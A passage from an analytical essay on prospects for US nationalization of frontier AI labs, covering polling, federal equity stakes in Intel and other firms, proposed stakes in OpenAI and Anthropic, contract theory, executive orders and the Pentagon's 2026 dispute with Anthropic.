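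The parties differ more on coercion. In February 2026, 54 percent of Republicans but only 28 percent of Democrats supported using emergency laws against AI companies. At the time, the Pentagon was threatening Anthropic on behalf of a Republican president. The figures might be quite different if a Democratic administration made the same threat, so they are better evidence of trust in Trump than of a settled view about private property.

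The Fox News poll shows that attitudes can also change quickly. In 2019, 58 percent of voters saw big government as the greater threat and 35 percent chose tech companies. By June 2026, Big Tech led by 5 points. A voter can fear Google more than the government and still not want the government to own Google. But a tradition that goes back to the first settlers can't by itself explain a change this large in seven years. Hartz could reply that Americans still distrust concentrated power but now see it in tech companies.

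These results don't show how voters would react if federal officials ran a lab, because the polls in the table covered shares, emergency laws and general fears. Support for the stock transfer was also mostly weak, with 21 percent of respondents to the unnamed version strongly in favor and 48 percent somewhat in favor. The industry could pay for an advertising campaign against a takeover, which could change many of those respondents' minds.

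### What politicians have done with the taboo

When the Obama administration took large stakes in General Motors and Chrysler, Republicans called it socialism, and their national chairman, Michael Steele, called it a power grab, as The Washington Times recalled in August 2025. Some Republicans still object to state ownership. Raw Story's *Trump 'blindsided' AI companies with bizarre plan to grab ownership stake* quotes Senator Rand Paul, who called the government's stake in Intel "a step toward socialism", and Senator Thom Tillis, who couldn't see how it fitted with free-market conservatism. But Trump told critics he would make similar deals "all day long", according to Associated Press (2025).

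Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) accuses Republicans and their allies in venture capital of hypocrisy. Marc Andreessen had recently said on a podcast that socialism never works, but Techdirt heard no protest from investors like him when Trump asked for shares in AI companies. The charge is too broad, because Sacks is also a venture capitalist and did protest. Still, the taboo against state ownership is much weaker when the people who usually enforce it make exceptions for their own side.

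Democrats have been cautious in a different way. Sanders said in June that he had discussed his bill with other senators, but Fortune reported that it had no official cosponsors. His colleagues may have doubted that it could pass, disliked its details or feared being called socialist. The Nation (2026) lists Governor Gavin Newsom of California and Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, among those who embraced versions of the idea. Politicians in both parties can evidently discuss public shareholdings without ruining their careers. The critics' claim about politicians is strongest when applied to having federal officials run the labs, which very few politicians have proposed.

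Some executives no longer trust the American taboo against nationalization to protect them. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Palantir's head, Alex Karp, who said he had been warning technology leaders for six months that the government would nationalize them. He thought too many of them relied on the belief that America would never do that. Karp blamed companies that boast about replacing workers with AI. Sacks partly agreed, conceding that Sanders's plan appeals even to conservatives, and blamed AI executives for frightening the public.

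### The advocates of public ownership

The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the kind of takeover that the critics consider unthinkable. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman 2026) argues that AI is a weapon of mass destruction controlled by a few oligarchs, and that the public must take it from them as a matter of sovereignty. Ackerman cites an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, and he calls such people's decision to keep developing it "capitalist nihilism". He would use the Defense Production Act to seize the companies without paying their owners.

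Ackerman's plan would conflict with the Fifth Amendment, and the Defense Production Act gives the president no general power to confiscate a company. His essay is more useful as evidence about the American left. He says he wants the left to get comfortable with talk of taking industries from their owners, which implies that it isn't comfortable yet. None of the recent books that inspired him proposed nationalization. Many of his own readers mistook an earlier version of the argument for a call to bail the companies out.

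Other advocates emphasize what a public lab could do. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* describes public labs that would refuse advertising, train only on licensed data and stop duplicating expensive training runs. This argument presents public ownership as a remedy for a market failure and does not depend on a general theory of socialism. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* relies on precedents, including Alaska, which has long paid its residents an annual dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. Alaska usually votes Republican, but its fund gives residents a share of investment returns and does not put state officials in charge of the companies whose stock it holds.

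People's Policy Project's *Popularist Public Ownership* (2026) argues that public ownership has become popular and that Democratic candidates should take it up. In a poll commissioned for the paper, many more Democratic voters supported than opposed "public ownership and operation" of AI. That wording is much closer to a formal takeover than Verasight's, but the sample included only Democrats. Grocery stores were among the industries these voters least wanted publicly owned, yet Zohran Mamdani was elected mayor of New York after promising to open some city-owned ones. The paper concludes that candidates can sell public ownership as a way to reduce living costs, but New York is far to the left of the states that decide who controls the Senate.

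The main advocate on the right is Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist and the host of the *War Room* podcast. He has argued that the government should make AI companies hand over half their equity, according to Nolan's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026). Sanders's tax would also take half the stock, although Nolan describes Bannon's proposal as going further. Bannon uses his podcast to attack AI companies for taking copyrighted work, destroying jobs and giving a handful of technologists too much power. In May, he and more than 60 other Trump supporters asked the president to have the government vet AI models before release, according to Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026).

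In September Bannon and Sanders spoke at the same event in Washington, where Bannon said that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs" (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). They disagreed about China: Sanders wanted a treaty with Beijing to pause the development of advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology. They might therefore agree that the government should take half of a lab's shares but disagree about how it should vote them. Bannon's support for public ownership and hostility to China put him closer than Sanders to Aschenbrenner's project, although Bannon wants to restrain the technology and Aschenbrenner wants to win a race.

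### Whether another name is enough

If Americans object mainly to the word nationalization, a president could avoid the objection by using a different word. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federally owned electricity company, is a good test because its opponents called it socialist. Congress created it in 1933 to produce power, control floods and develop a poor region. When a senator asked Roosevelt how he would explain the political philosophy behind it, he said he would call it "neither fish nor fowl" and promise that the people of the valley would like the taste.

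Private utilities fought the TVA in court and lost. In 1939 the TVA and local governments bought one utility's Tennessee electricity business for $78.6 million, replacing a private owner with public ones. President Eisenhower later cited the TVA as an example of "creeping socialism" but did not sell it. When the Obama administration raised the possibility of a sale in 2013, Tennessee's Republican senator Lamar Alexander objected. Roosevelt's choice of words may have helped the TVA at the start, but cheap electricity did more to protect it afterwards.

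The government took over airport screening much faster. Until 2001, airlines hired private contractors to search passengers. A month after the September 11 attacks, the Senate voted 100 to 0 to make the screeners federal employees. House Republican leaders preferred contractors under federal supervision, but Congress adopted the Senate's approach that November. Supporters compared screeners to police officers and border agents, which made the change a question of security instead of ownership. The government replaced the contractors without buying them. One of them, Huntleigh USA, sued for compensation and lost its appeal in 2008.

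A more recent proposal failed even though it was also justified on security grounds. In January 2018 a leaked White House memo suggested that the federal government build a national 5G mobile network to protect it from China. Newspapers quickly described this as nationalization, all five members of the FCC criticized it, and the administration soon played it down. The plan had a Republican White House, a strategic technology and a Chinese threat in its favor, and a plan to take over AI labs might have the same advantages.

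The 5G plan differed from the other two because mobile companies were ready to build the network themselves. In the 1930s private utilities had left most farms in the Tennessee Valley without electricity, and in 2001 hijackers had got past the airlines' security contractors. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that Americans will accept federal operation, even under an unpopular label, after private companies have visibly failed at something the public cares about. Most voters do not yet think the leading AI labs have failed that badly.

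Existing law would still slow down a president who had public support. The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 bars federal agencies from creating or acquiring a corporation to do government work unless Congress specifically authorizes it. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, told Nolan that the administration would probably need permission from Congress, or a suitable government-affiliated body, even to hold shares that companies donated. Congress could authorize a takeover in the same vote that created a federal lab, so the rules mainly prevent a president from acquiring a lab without a public debate, in which opponents could call the plan nationalization.

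## Federal shareholdings since 2025

In August 2025 the Trump administration acquired about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel without asking Congress for a new law or new money. Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), in *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety*, count more than 20 companies in which the administration has taken stakes. They write for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes the practice. These stakes show that the US government is willing to own parts of companies in general, but it may still be unwilling to own AI labs or to take ownership that lets it run a company.

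### How the government got a tenth of Intel

The federal government paid for its Intel shares with money it had already awarded the company. By August 2025 the Commerce Department had given Intel $2.2 billion in CHIPS Act grants and still owed it $5.7 billion. Intel could also expect $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a program to make chips for the Pentagon.

In early August, Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to China. Tan met Trump at the White House on August 11, and Intel signed the deal on August 22. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan 2026) describes company records that came out in a shareholder's lawsuit. A Commerce Department lawyer told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The lawyer accepted that the board could refuse, but said he could not predict the consequences if it did. According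 to the minutes, the directors found the terms unattractive. They approved the deal two days later.

The shareholder, Richard Paisner, alleges that the board gave in to extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the board negotiated and won better terms, including the immediate release of Intel's grants. A judge will hear the case on December 10.

Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing for investors, gives the terms.

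1. The Commerce Department pays out the remaining $5.7 billion of CHIPS money and receives 274.6 million shares, at $20.74 each.
2. Intel places another 158.7 million shares in escrow. The department receives them, at $20 each, as it pays Intel the $3.2 billion for Secure Enclave.
3. The department also gets warrants, which are rights to buy 240.5 million more shares at $20. It can use them only within five years, and only if Intel's ownership of its chip factories falls below 51 percent.

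The government agreed to take 433.3 million Intel shares, or 9.9 percent of the company, for $8.9 billion. *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026) values them at about $24 billion on November 6, 2026. That is 2.75 times what the government paid, but down from $61 billion on June 22.

The government's stake has also shrunk as a proportion of the company, to about 8 percent. Intel had 5.02 billion shares in March (Intel, 2026). Intel's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) announced the sale of about 242 million new shares in August. At $95 a share, the sale raised roughly $23 billion, more than twice what the government had invested, so having a federal shareholder evidently did not deter private investors.

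### What the Intel shares let the government do

The government gets no seat on Intel's board and no right to inside information, as Intel announced when it signed the deal. Its shares do carry votes, although OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said they would not. The government must normally vote as the board recommends. This protects Intel's managers, because a shareholder who opposes them starts with about 8 percent of the votes against him.

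The department may vote as it likes only when a proposal would break the agreement, make it much harder for Intel to meet its obligations under the agreement, or seriously damage Intel's relationship with the government. The last condition could matter a great deal at an AI lab. If the government held 5 percent of OpenAI on Intel's terms and some shareholders proposed a ban on military work, officials could vote against the ban even if the board supported it, though with 5 percent of the votes they might well lose.

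The warrants give the government influence over whether Intel sells most of its factories, but not a veto. If Intel did sell them, the government could buy shares for $20 each that were worth $56 in early November. At the November price, it would gain more than $8 billion at the other shareholders' expense. Intel's directors would have to take that cost into account before agreeing to a sale.

In other respects the deal reduced the government's formal power over Intel. It released the company from most of the obligations attached to its grants, except those for Secure Enclave. The government also gave up its right to reclaim the $2.2 billion it had already paid, or to share in the profits from the projects that money supported. As an investor, it has promised to support Intel's management.

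### US Steel's golden share and the other holdings

The government has much more say at US Steel, although it owns almost none of it. When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought US Steel in June 2025, Trump made a golden share a condition of his approval. The share pays no dividend. Without the consent of the president or someone he names, US Steel may not:

- move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, or its legal home out of the country
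- change its name
- cut or delay the investment that Nippon Steel promised
- transfer production or jobs abroad
- close certain plants before agreed dates, apart from temporary shutdowns.

In September 2025 US Steel planned to stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. It dropped the plan after Lutnick told the company the administration would use its rights to block it.

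| Company | What the government holds | How it got the holding |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | 433.3 million shares, some of them in escrow | Released $8.9 billion that it had already awarded to Intel |
| MP Materials, a rare earth miner | Preferred stock and warrants that could become about 15 percent of the company | Invested $400 million and guaranteed a minimum price for some of the company's output |
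| Lithium Americas, which is developing a mine in Nevada | Warrants for 5 percent of the company and 5 percent of the mine | Eased the terms of a federal loan |
| US Steel | One golden share | Approved the sale to Nippon Steel |

Lichtenberg adds IBM and the chipmaker GlobalFoundries, both in connection with quantum computing. The most complete total comes from the Chinese financial site 中财网, whose *美国政府267亿投30家公司 英特尔持股已值420亿* (2026) counted 30 deals by July 2026, for about $26.7 billion. Several agencies, including the departments of Commerce, Defense and Energy, hold the stakes, and the government publishes no single list of them.

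### Proposals for the AI companies

According to NOTUS, Sam Altman suggested to Trump in early 2025, before the Intel deal, that OpenAI could give the federal government shares. In April 2026 OpenAI published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, which proposed a Public Wealth Fund to give Americans a share in the growth from AI. Axios' *Trump: U.S. stake in AI giants "could be a beautiful thing"* reports discussions of stakes of 1 to 5 percent.

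On June 2, 2026, Bernie Sanders announced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would impose a one-time tax of 50 percent on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. A public fund would hold the shares, vote them, appoint directors and pay dividends to the public. If Anthropic paid the tax in new stock, it would have to issue about 18 billion shares, as many as it already had, and a founder's 2 percent stake would fall to 1 percent.

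Three days later Trump told reporters that companies could give "pieces" of themselves to the American public, which he hoped would make people like AI better. He said his economic views were in some respects not far from Sanders's, but Axios noted that he was discussing voluntary stakes rather than a tax. Anthropic was not taking part, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026).

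Lichtenberg objected that a government stake in companies that lose tens of billions of dollars a year would be a bailout. That would be true if the government bought its shares. If a lab donated them, the Treasury would spend nothing at first, although officials might later be more willing to rescue a company that the public partly owned.

At the start of July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) describes a proposal for all the leading AI companies to contribute 5 percent each. OpenAI's investors would then not be the only ones to give up equity.

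PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) cites a source who told Reuters that Anthropic and the White House still had not discussed a stake. The company nevertheless had reasons to stay on good terms with the administration. In June the Commerce Department, which holds the Intel shares, had imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's most advanced models, though it later lifted them.

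TIME magazine interviewed Trump on September 28 and published the interview on October 1. Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that Trump said no when asked whether he would nationalize the frontier labs. The interviewers then asked why the government did not take shares in the labs, as it had with Intel. Trump replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that." He said the Intel stake had made the government about $60 billion, which is more than its paper gain of $52 billion at the June peak. By early December he had announced no stake in a frontier lab.

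### How to get shares without an appropriation

Intel, US Steel, OpenAI's offer and Sanders's bill represent four ways for the government to acquire shares without a new appropriation.

| Route | Where the shares come from | What Congress must do | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converting grants, as at Intel | The company issues them in return for money that Congress appropriated earlier | Nothing new, if the courts accept the deal | Votes that mostly follow the board |
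| A condition of approval, as at US Steel | The company issues one special share | Nothing new | A veto over listed decisions |
| A gift, as OpenAI discussed | The company donates them | Probably authorize the government to hold them | About 5 percent of the votes, unless the terms limit them |
| A tax in stock, as Sanders proposes | The company must hand them over | Pass a tax law | Half the votes, and seats on the board |

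The government could hardly acquire shares in the leading labs by converting grants, as it did with Intel, because it doesn't owe them large grants. The $8.9 billion that paid for a tenth of Intel would also have bought only about 0.5 percent of Anthropic at its first-day value, and the $26.7 billion used for all 30 deals would have bought 1.5 percent.

Even the government's stake in Intel has an uncertain legal basis. Congress appropriated the money for it as subsidies, and Huddleston and DeHaven argue that the administration's equity deals lack clear legal authority. Intel warned investors that a court, Congress or a later administration could find the deal unauthorized and void.

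The government pays nothing for a golden share, but it needs something to offer in return. It could demand one from US Steel because the company's sale to a foreign buyer needed approval on national security grounds. If an American AI lab needed an export license or clearance for a large foreign investment, officials could set a similar condition. They might ask for a veto over publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), moving a data center overseas or selling the company. If the veto also covered what the lab trains next and who may use it, the government would have something close to the legal power to run the lab, which would be close to a formal takeover.

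Huddleston and DeHaven point out that OpenAI's gift would be voluntary only in a limited sense, because the labs depend on the government for contracts and approvals. A 5 percent stake would give the government much less control than it already has through that dependence. The stake's main value to officials would be financial, since it would be worth up to $62 billion at the valuation OpenAI has been seeking.

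Sanders's tax is the only one of the four that could give the government something close to control of a whole company. The fund would have half the votes and seats on the board, so public representatives could argue against a model's release beforehand. Huddleston and DeHaven expect the fund to use these powers to stop decisions it considered harmful and to push for ones it liked.

The law professor Ilya Somin argues that the tax would in effect be an unconstitutional taking of property. If the courts agreed, the government would have to give up the shares or pay for them, and the objection from private capital would again apply in full.

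### A step toward control or a reason to leave the labs alone

Huddleston and DeHaven fear that small stakes will lead to larger ones. DeHaven argued in an earlier essay that Trump had set the precedent Sanders now wants to use. Once both parties accept that the government may own parts of private companies, they only have to decide who will use that power and for what. A president who wants profits may accept a passive share, but a successor who wants to slow AI down or protect jobs could ask for voting rights and board seats.

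Some advocates on the left reason this way. Chen describes federal stakes as one part of an ambitious industrial policy and criticizes the administration's aims, but wants later governments to redirect this power to help workers instead of giving it up. Sanders, however, had already proposed in 2022 that chipmakers give the government shares or warrants in return for CHIPS Act grants, so he did not get the idea from Trump. The Intel deal mostly made his position easier to defend, because Republicans who accept the Intel stake can no longer say that the government must never own shares.

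The bailout of General Motors is evidence against the precedent argument. The government took about 60 percent of the company in 2009, far more than it holds in Intel. It sold its last shares in 2013, having lost roughly $10 billion on the bailout, and did not take permanent control of the car industry. But the Obama administration always described the bailout as temporary, and Trump has no such plan for Intel. In May he said that he "should have asked for more" of the company and could sell the shares slowly, according to Malay Mail (2026).

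A passive stake could also have the opposite effect from the one Cato's writers fear. Axios points out that a government with shares in AI companies would have a financial incentive to help them grow, which fits Trump's existing policy of light regulation. A takeover or a strict safety rule would reduce the value of the government's investment. Huddleston and DeHaven share NetChoice's worry about this conflict of interest, and add that the government might favor a lab it partly owns over its rivals when a federal office makes purchases.

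The Treasury would have only a weak incentive to protect the value of its shares. If a new rule cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, a government that owned 5 percent of the company would lose about $6 billion on paper, less than it borrows in two days. The incentive might be much stronger for a president who likes to boast about his returns. The Commerce Department's lawyer was already offering Intel government help when he told the company to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers.

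Neither argument adequately accounts for the powers that governments have without owning shares. In November 2026 Trump joined an Nvidia board meeting by phone to argue for the return of Jensen Huang as chief executive, according to a Semafor report cited in *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* (Mollman). The directors had removed Huang less than two weeks earlier. Hours after the call, Nvidia announced that they had voted unanimously to reinstate him. The company said senior officials had helped persuade it that his return posed no risk to national security. *Trump says he talked Nvidia’s board into reinstating Jensen Huang* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes an expert who calls the administration's growing role in business "chaotic state capitalism".

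Trump influenced the choice of a chief executive at Nvidia through a phone call, while the Intel agreement obliges the government to vote for the board's candidates. US Steel had to reverse a decision because of a government share with no investment value. These cases suggest that the size of a federal stake is a poor guide to federal control. Cato is probably right that the Intel deal will make further shareholdings easier, but the government's vetoes, permits and contracts are a better first indication of how close it is to running a lab.

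### What the stakes mean for the four objections

The federal shareholdings acquired since 2025 weaken the cultural objection most. Its second premise is that politicians who propose state ownership lose votes and allies. Senators Rand Paul and Thom Tillis objected to the Intel deal on grounds that apply to any holding, however passive, but the administration did not need their votes and went on to make many more deals. Their opposition would matter more if Trump needed congressional approval to accept OpenAI's shares, because a few Republicans could then help to block the plan. Tillis, however, leaves the Senate in January 2027.

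The hostility to having officials run a company remains. The administration promised not to interfere in Intel's management, and Trump describes government stakes as partnerships and investments. He would have less reason for either if he thought voters would welcome federal managers.

The objection from private capital is somewhat weaker against minority stakes, because the government can get them without paying. It is only slightly weaker against a takeover, because the government would still have to buy a majority of Anthropic at full price, and nobody has suggested that a lab might give away a majority stake.

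The Intel case also weakens the premise that companies can use their political influence to stop the government. Intel's directors disliked the terms but accepted them within days of the Commerce Department's warning. However, Intel was in an unusually weak position because the president was attacking its chief executive and $8.9 billion in federal money was at stake. Anthropic has just raised more than $100 billion from private investors and could refuse more easily, while OpenAI did not need to be pressed.

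Critics who expect Washington to rely on contracts and partnership must now allow for shareholdings as well. The administration already had grants and contracts with Intel but still chose to take shares, so officials sometimes prefer an unfamiliar method to a familiar one. It chose shares partly because they were cheap, whereas the critics assume that officials avoid methods that are both unfamiliar and more expensive, as a formal takeover of a lab would be. Trump's answer to TIME fits the critics' prediction, although it does not bind him or his successor.

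## Why both parties prefer contracts and partnership

The US government usually gets the technology it needs without owning the companies that make it. It buys fighter jets from Lockheed Martin and computing power from Amazon, and various laws let it inspect private producers, restrict their exports and have its own orders filled first. Critics of the nationalization forecast expect presidents of both parties to deal with AI labs similarly. The record since 2023 mostly supports them, although the Trump administration's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 did not look much like partnership.

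### The comparison with electricity

In July 2024, one critic of Aschenbrenner accepted his premises that spending on AI would rise a hundredfold, that the money would produce AGI, and that AGI would be essential in war. But the critic argued that the same reasoning would have predicted a Manhattan Project for electricity. Every tank and missile factory depends on electricity, which spread quickly and strengthened the countries that had it. Yet private companies did most of the development, and the government became one customer among many. Steel, explosives and computers have similar histories.

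The critic argues that a government can keep a weapon secret by protecting only the last stages of production. A foreign power that has electricity and jet engines still can't build a B-2 bomber without the blueprints and the engineers. Nuclear weapons are unusual in that the government controls most of their production chain.

The comparison works if an AI model is a raw material that the armed forces must combine with their own secret data and software. Good evidence supported that view in 2024, when a company could build the valuable part of an AI product without owning a model. GPT-4 alone solved about 2 percent of the problems in a test of real software work, while Devin, a product that gave a model tools for planning and running code, solved 14 to 23 percent.

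By 2026 models could do much more on their own, and Anthropic judged one of them, Mythos, too dangerous for general release. According to The Cairo Review, reports in early June suggested that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. A model like that is closer to a weapon than electricity is. But critics of the nationalization forecast would have predicted that the NSA could use it without owning Anthropic, and it did not need to own the company.

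Espionage is a harder problem for the comparison. Unlike a power grid, a model's weights could be copied by a spy and run wherever there were enough chips. If the model is the secret, the government has to protect the lab as well as the last stages of production. That is a good reason for guards and security clearances, neither of which requires federal ownership.

Dean Ball, who later advised the Trump White House on AI, drew the same comparison in Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*. He was responding to a commission on China that Congress had created, which in November 2024 recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The commission proposed to run even this program through multiyear contracts with AI and cloud companies, and to give its orders the Pentagon's highest priority rating. Ball explains that the rating would put the government first in line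 for chips and data centers but would not let it seize them.

### Measures short of ownership

The critics who set out the idea of soft nationalization in 2024 argued that the right combination of lesser measures would satisfy the government's security needs in nearly every scenario. Inspectors and licenses for training runs would deal with spies and dangerous research. Officials could keep a model from adversaries by approving its customers, as they already approve arms exports. They could get models for the military through a contract or a joint project.

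These critics also think officials would see a takeover as self-defeating. Competition among private labs is part of the reason the United States leads in AI, and merging the labs would end that competition.

Nobody has tried most of the lesser measures on an AI lab, so the claim that they would be enough is a judgment. Some, such as licensing, would probably need a new law. Most of them make a lab disclose or refrain from something. An inspector can report that a lab is neglecting the military's problems, but can't make its researchers work on them with any enthusiasm.

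### Incomplete contracts

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) gives a general theory of when a government should buy a service and when it should provide the service itself. The theory starts from the fact that no contract covers everything. If one did, ownership would hardly matter, because the government could give a contractor the same instructions as its own employees.

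Their model has a government and a manager who runs a facility, such as a prison.

1. The two sides agree on a price for a basic service. They cannot foresee every situation, so the contract has gaps.
2. The manager looks for ways to change the service. Some changes save money but lower quality, such as hiring fewer guards. Others raise quality.
3. None of these changes breaks the contract, so the owner of the facility decides whether to make them. Economists call this power residual control.
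4. A private owner can cut costs without asking and keep the whole saving. To profit from better quality, the owner must negotiate a higher price with the government, and the model assumes that they split the gain equally.
5. A government employee needs permission for both kinds of change. The employee gets half of the gain that would disappear if the government hired someone else to carry out the idea. The letter λ (lambda) stands for that fraction of the gain, from 0 for an employee who is easy to replace to 1 for one who is irreplaceable.

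The table shows how much each manager counts a dollar of each effect.

| | Money saved | Damage to quality from the saving | Improvement in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for society | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Private owner | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Government employee | λ/2 | λ/2 | λ/2 |

Each manager adds effort until another dollar's worth returns only a dollar. If *e* is the effort spent on cutting costs, *c(e)* the saving and *b(e)* the damage, the best level of effort for society is where *c′(e) − b′(e)* = 1. The private owner ignores the damage and continues until *c′(e)* = 1, and so cuts costs too much.

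Suppose an intelligence agency needs a lab to analyze foreign software. The lab's manager could relax security checks, which would save $10 million, cause $8 million of damage and take $5 million worth of effort. The manager could also improve the analysis, which would be worth $30 million and take $10 million worth of effort. Let λ be one half.

A private owner relaxes the security checks and makes the improvement, because $10 million is more than $5 million, and half of $30 million is more than $10 million. Society loses $3 million from the first change and gains $20 million from the second. A government employee would receive only a quarter of each net gain, or $0.5 million and $7.5 million, and so makes neither change. Private ownership is therefore better by $17 million. But if the improvement were worth only $12 million, the private owner would skip it and still relax the security checks.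 Society would then lose $3 million, so government ownership would be better.

Hart and colleagues conclude that weapons production belongs in private hands, because innovation matters a great deal there and a contract can specify how far a missile must fly. They conclude that the government should conduct foreign policy itself, because nobody can predict what it will require. If a private company ran the State Department, it could demand more money every time the president changed course, a problem economists call holdup.

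They are most worried about holdup in the armed forces. A company that owned the country's nuclear weapons could threaten to withhold them in an emergency. A general could make the same threat, but the government can dismiss a general on suspicion. It would have to wait for a company to clearly breach its contract before acting, which might be too late.

### Which conditions frontier AI meets

| Condition | How it applies to frontier AI | What it favors |
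|---|---|---|
| Better quality is very valuable | New models overtake old ones within months | Private supply |
| The buyer can specify and test performance | Possible for finding software flaws, much harder for advice in a war nobody foresaw | Private supply for the first, ownership for the second |
| Cost-cutting does damage that a contract can't prevent | A lab could neglect security or rush its safety tests | Ownership, unless inspectors can catch it |
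| The supplier can exploit changes in the buyer's needs | The military may want a use that the contract forbids | Ownership, unless a rival can supply it |
| Employees are hard to replace | A few researchers matter a great deal | A weaker case for private supply |

The last row follows from the fact that, in the model, an irreplaceable government researcher can bargain for as large a share of an improvement as a private owner could. This may be surprising, because critics often cite scarce talent as a reason to leave the labs alone. Federal pay limits would prevent such a bargain in practice unless Congress lifted them.

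Frontier AI differs from Hart and colleagues' model in two other ways. They assume that the harm from lower quality never exceeds the money saved by cutting costs, but a lab that saved a few million dollars on security could lose an AI model worth billions. They also assume that the government is the supplier's only customer. AI labs have millions of others, who reward them for better models. Those customers strengthen the case for private supply, but they also make it possible for a lab to refuse the government. Anthropic's 2025 Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million, about what the company took in every day in the third quarter of 2026.

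By these conditions, the government should generally buy models but decide for itself when to use them in war. It already divides the work this way with aircraft, which Boeing builds and Air Force officers fly. But an AI lab decides during training what a model will refuse to do, so the lab has some influence over the model's use long after delivery.

### What Biden and Trump have done

Joe Biden's order of October 2023, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14110* (2023), relied partly on compulsion. According to the Cairo Review, the order used the Defense Production Act to make developers of powerful models report their safety tests and large computing clusters. The developers still decided what to train and when to release it. A national security memorandum of October 2024 directed defense and intelligence agencies to adopt frontier models faster and to make it easier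 for new suppliers to sell to them. It also made the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, the labs' main contact for voluntary testing.

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office but kept the institute, which his administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Google, xAI and Microsoft later joined OpenAI and Anthropic in letting it evaluate their models, although the Commerce Department soon took down the page announcing this.

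The Trump administration has also used federal purchasing to influence the models. Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) describes a requirement that frontier models sold to the government reflect "objective truth" instead of ideological bias. The Action Plan, released in July 2025, also recommended that the Pentagon make agreements with cloud companies for priority access to their computers in a national emergency. That summer the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. For the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department made agreements with 24 organizations, including several of these companies.

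The White House's order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, extends this approach to dangerous models. A company may ask the government whether a model it is developing counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, using classified tests of the model's ability to carry out cyber operations. If the model qualifies, the company may give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The public may have to wait longer.

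The order says that this part of it does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Trump had called off the signing of an earlier version in May, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) notes that the new framework closely resembles the Biden requirement that Trump had revoked, except that Biden's was mandatory.

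The two presidents disagreed about how much to demand from the labs, but neither used these measures to take ownership. Trump has since said he would not nationalize the labs. His order may be less voluntary than it looks, since the Cairo Review reports that several AI executives now believe the government expects early access to their models regardless of its terms.

### Senator Blackburn's draft

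The main exception is Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, released in March 2026, which mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence. The draft is nearly 300 pages long, according to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026).

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) says the draft would direct the Department of Energy to study nationalization. The draft would not give the government authority to take over a lab. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill with a similar provision, so members of both parties have shown interest in the idea.

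Senator Marsha Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act is a discussion draft, which senators circulate for comment before formally introducing a bill. In April 2026 her office was still gathering endorsements. One endorsement in her office's *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* praised the plan to have the Energy Department test the most advanced systems and did not dwell on ownership. The draft lists nationalization as an option, but most of its pages regulate companies that would stay private.

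### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The hardest test of partnership began in July 2025, when Anthropic signed a contract with the Pentagon. The company called the deal "a new chapter" in its support for national security, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic and the Pentagon Need Real Alignment on AI* (2026). Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited the military from using its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

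In January 2026 Hegseth told his department to put the phrase "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed, based on the later court opinion. On February 24 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until February 27 to accept the phrase. The Pentagon offered new contract language, but Anthropic found it inadequate and refused on February 26. Amodei said the company could not agree "in good conscience", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Rejects Latest Pentagon Offer, Escalating AI Feud* (2026).

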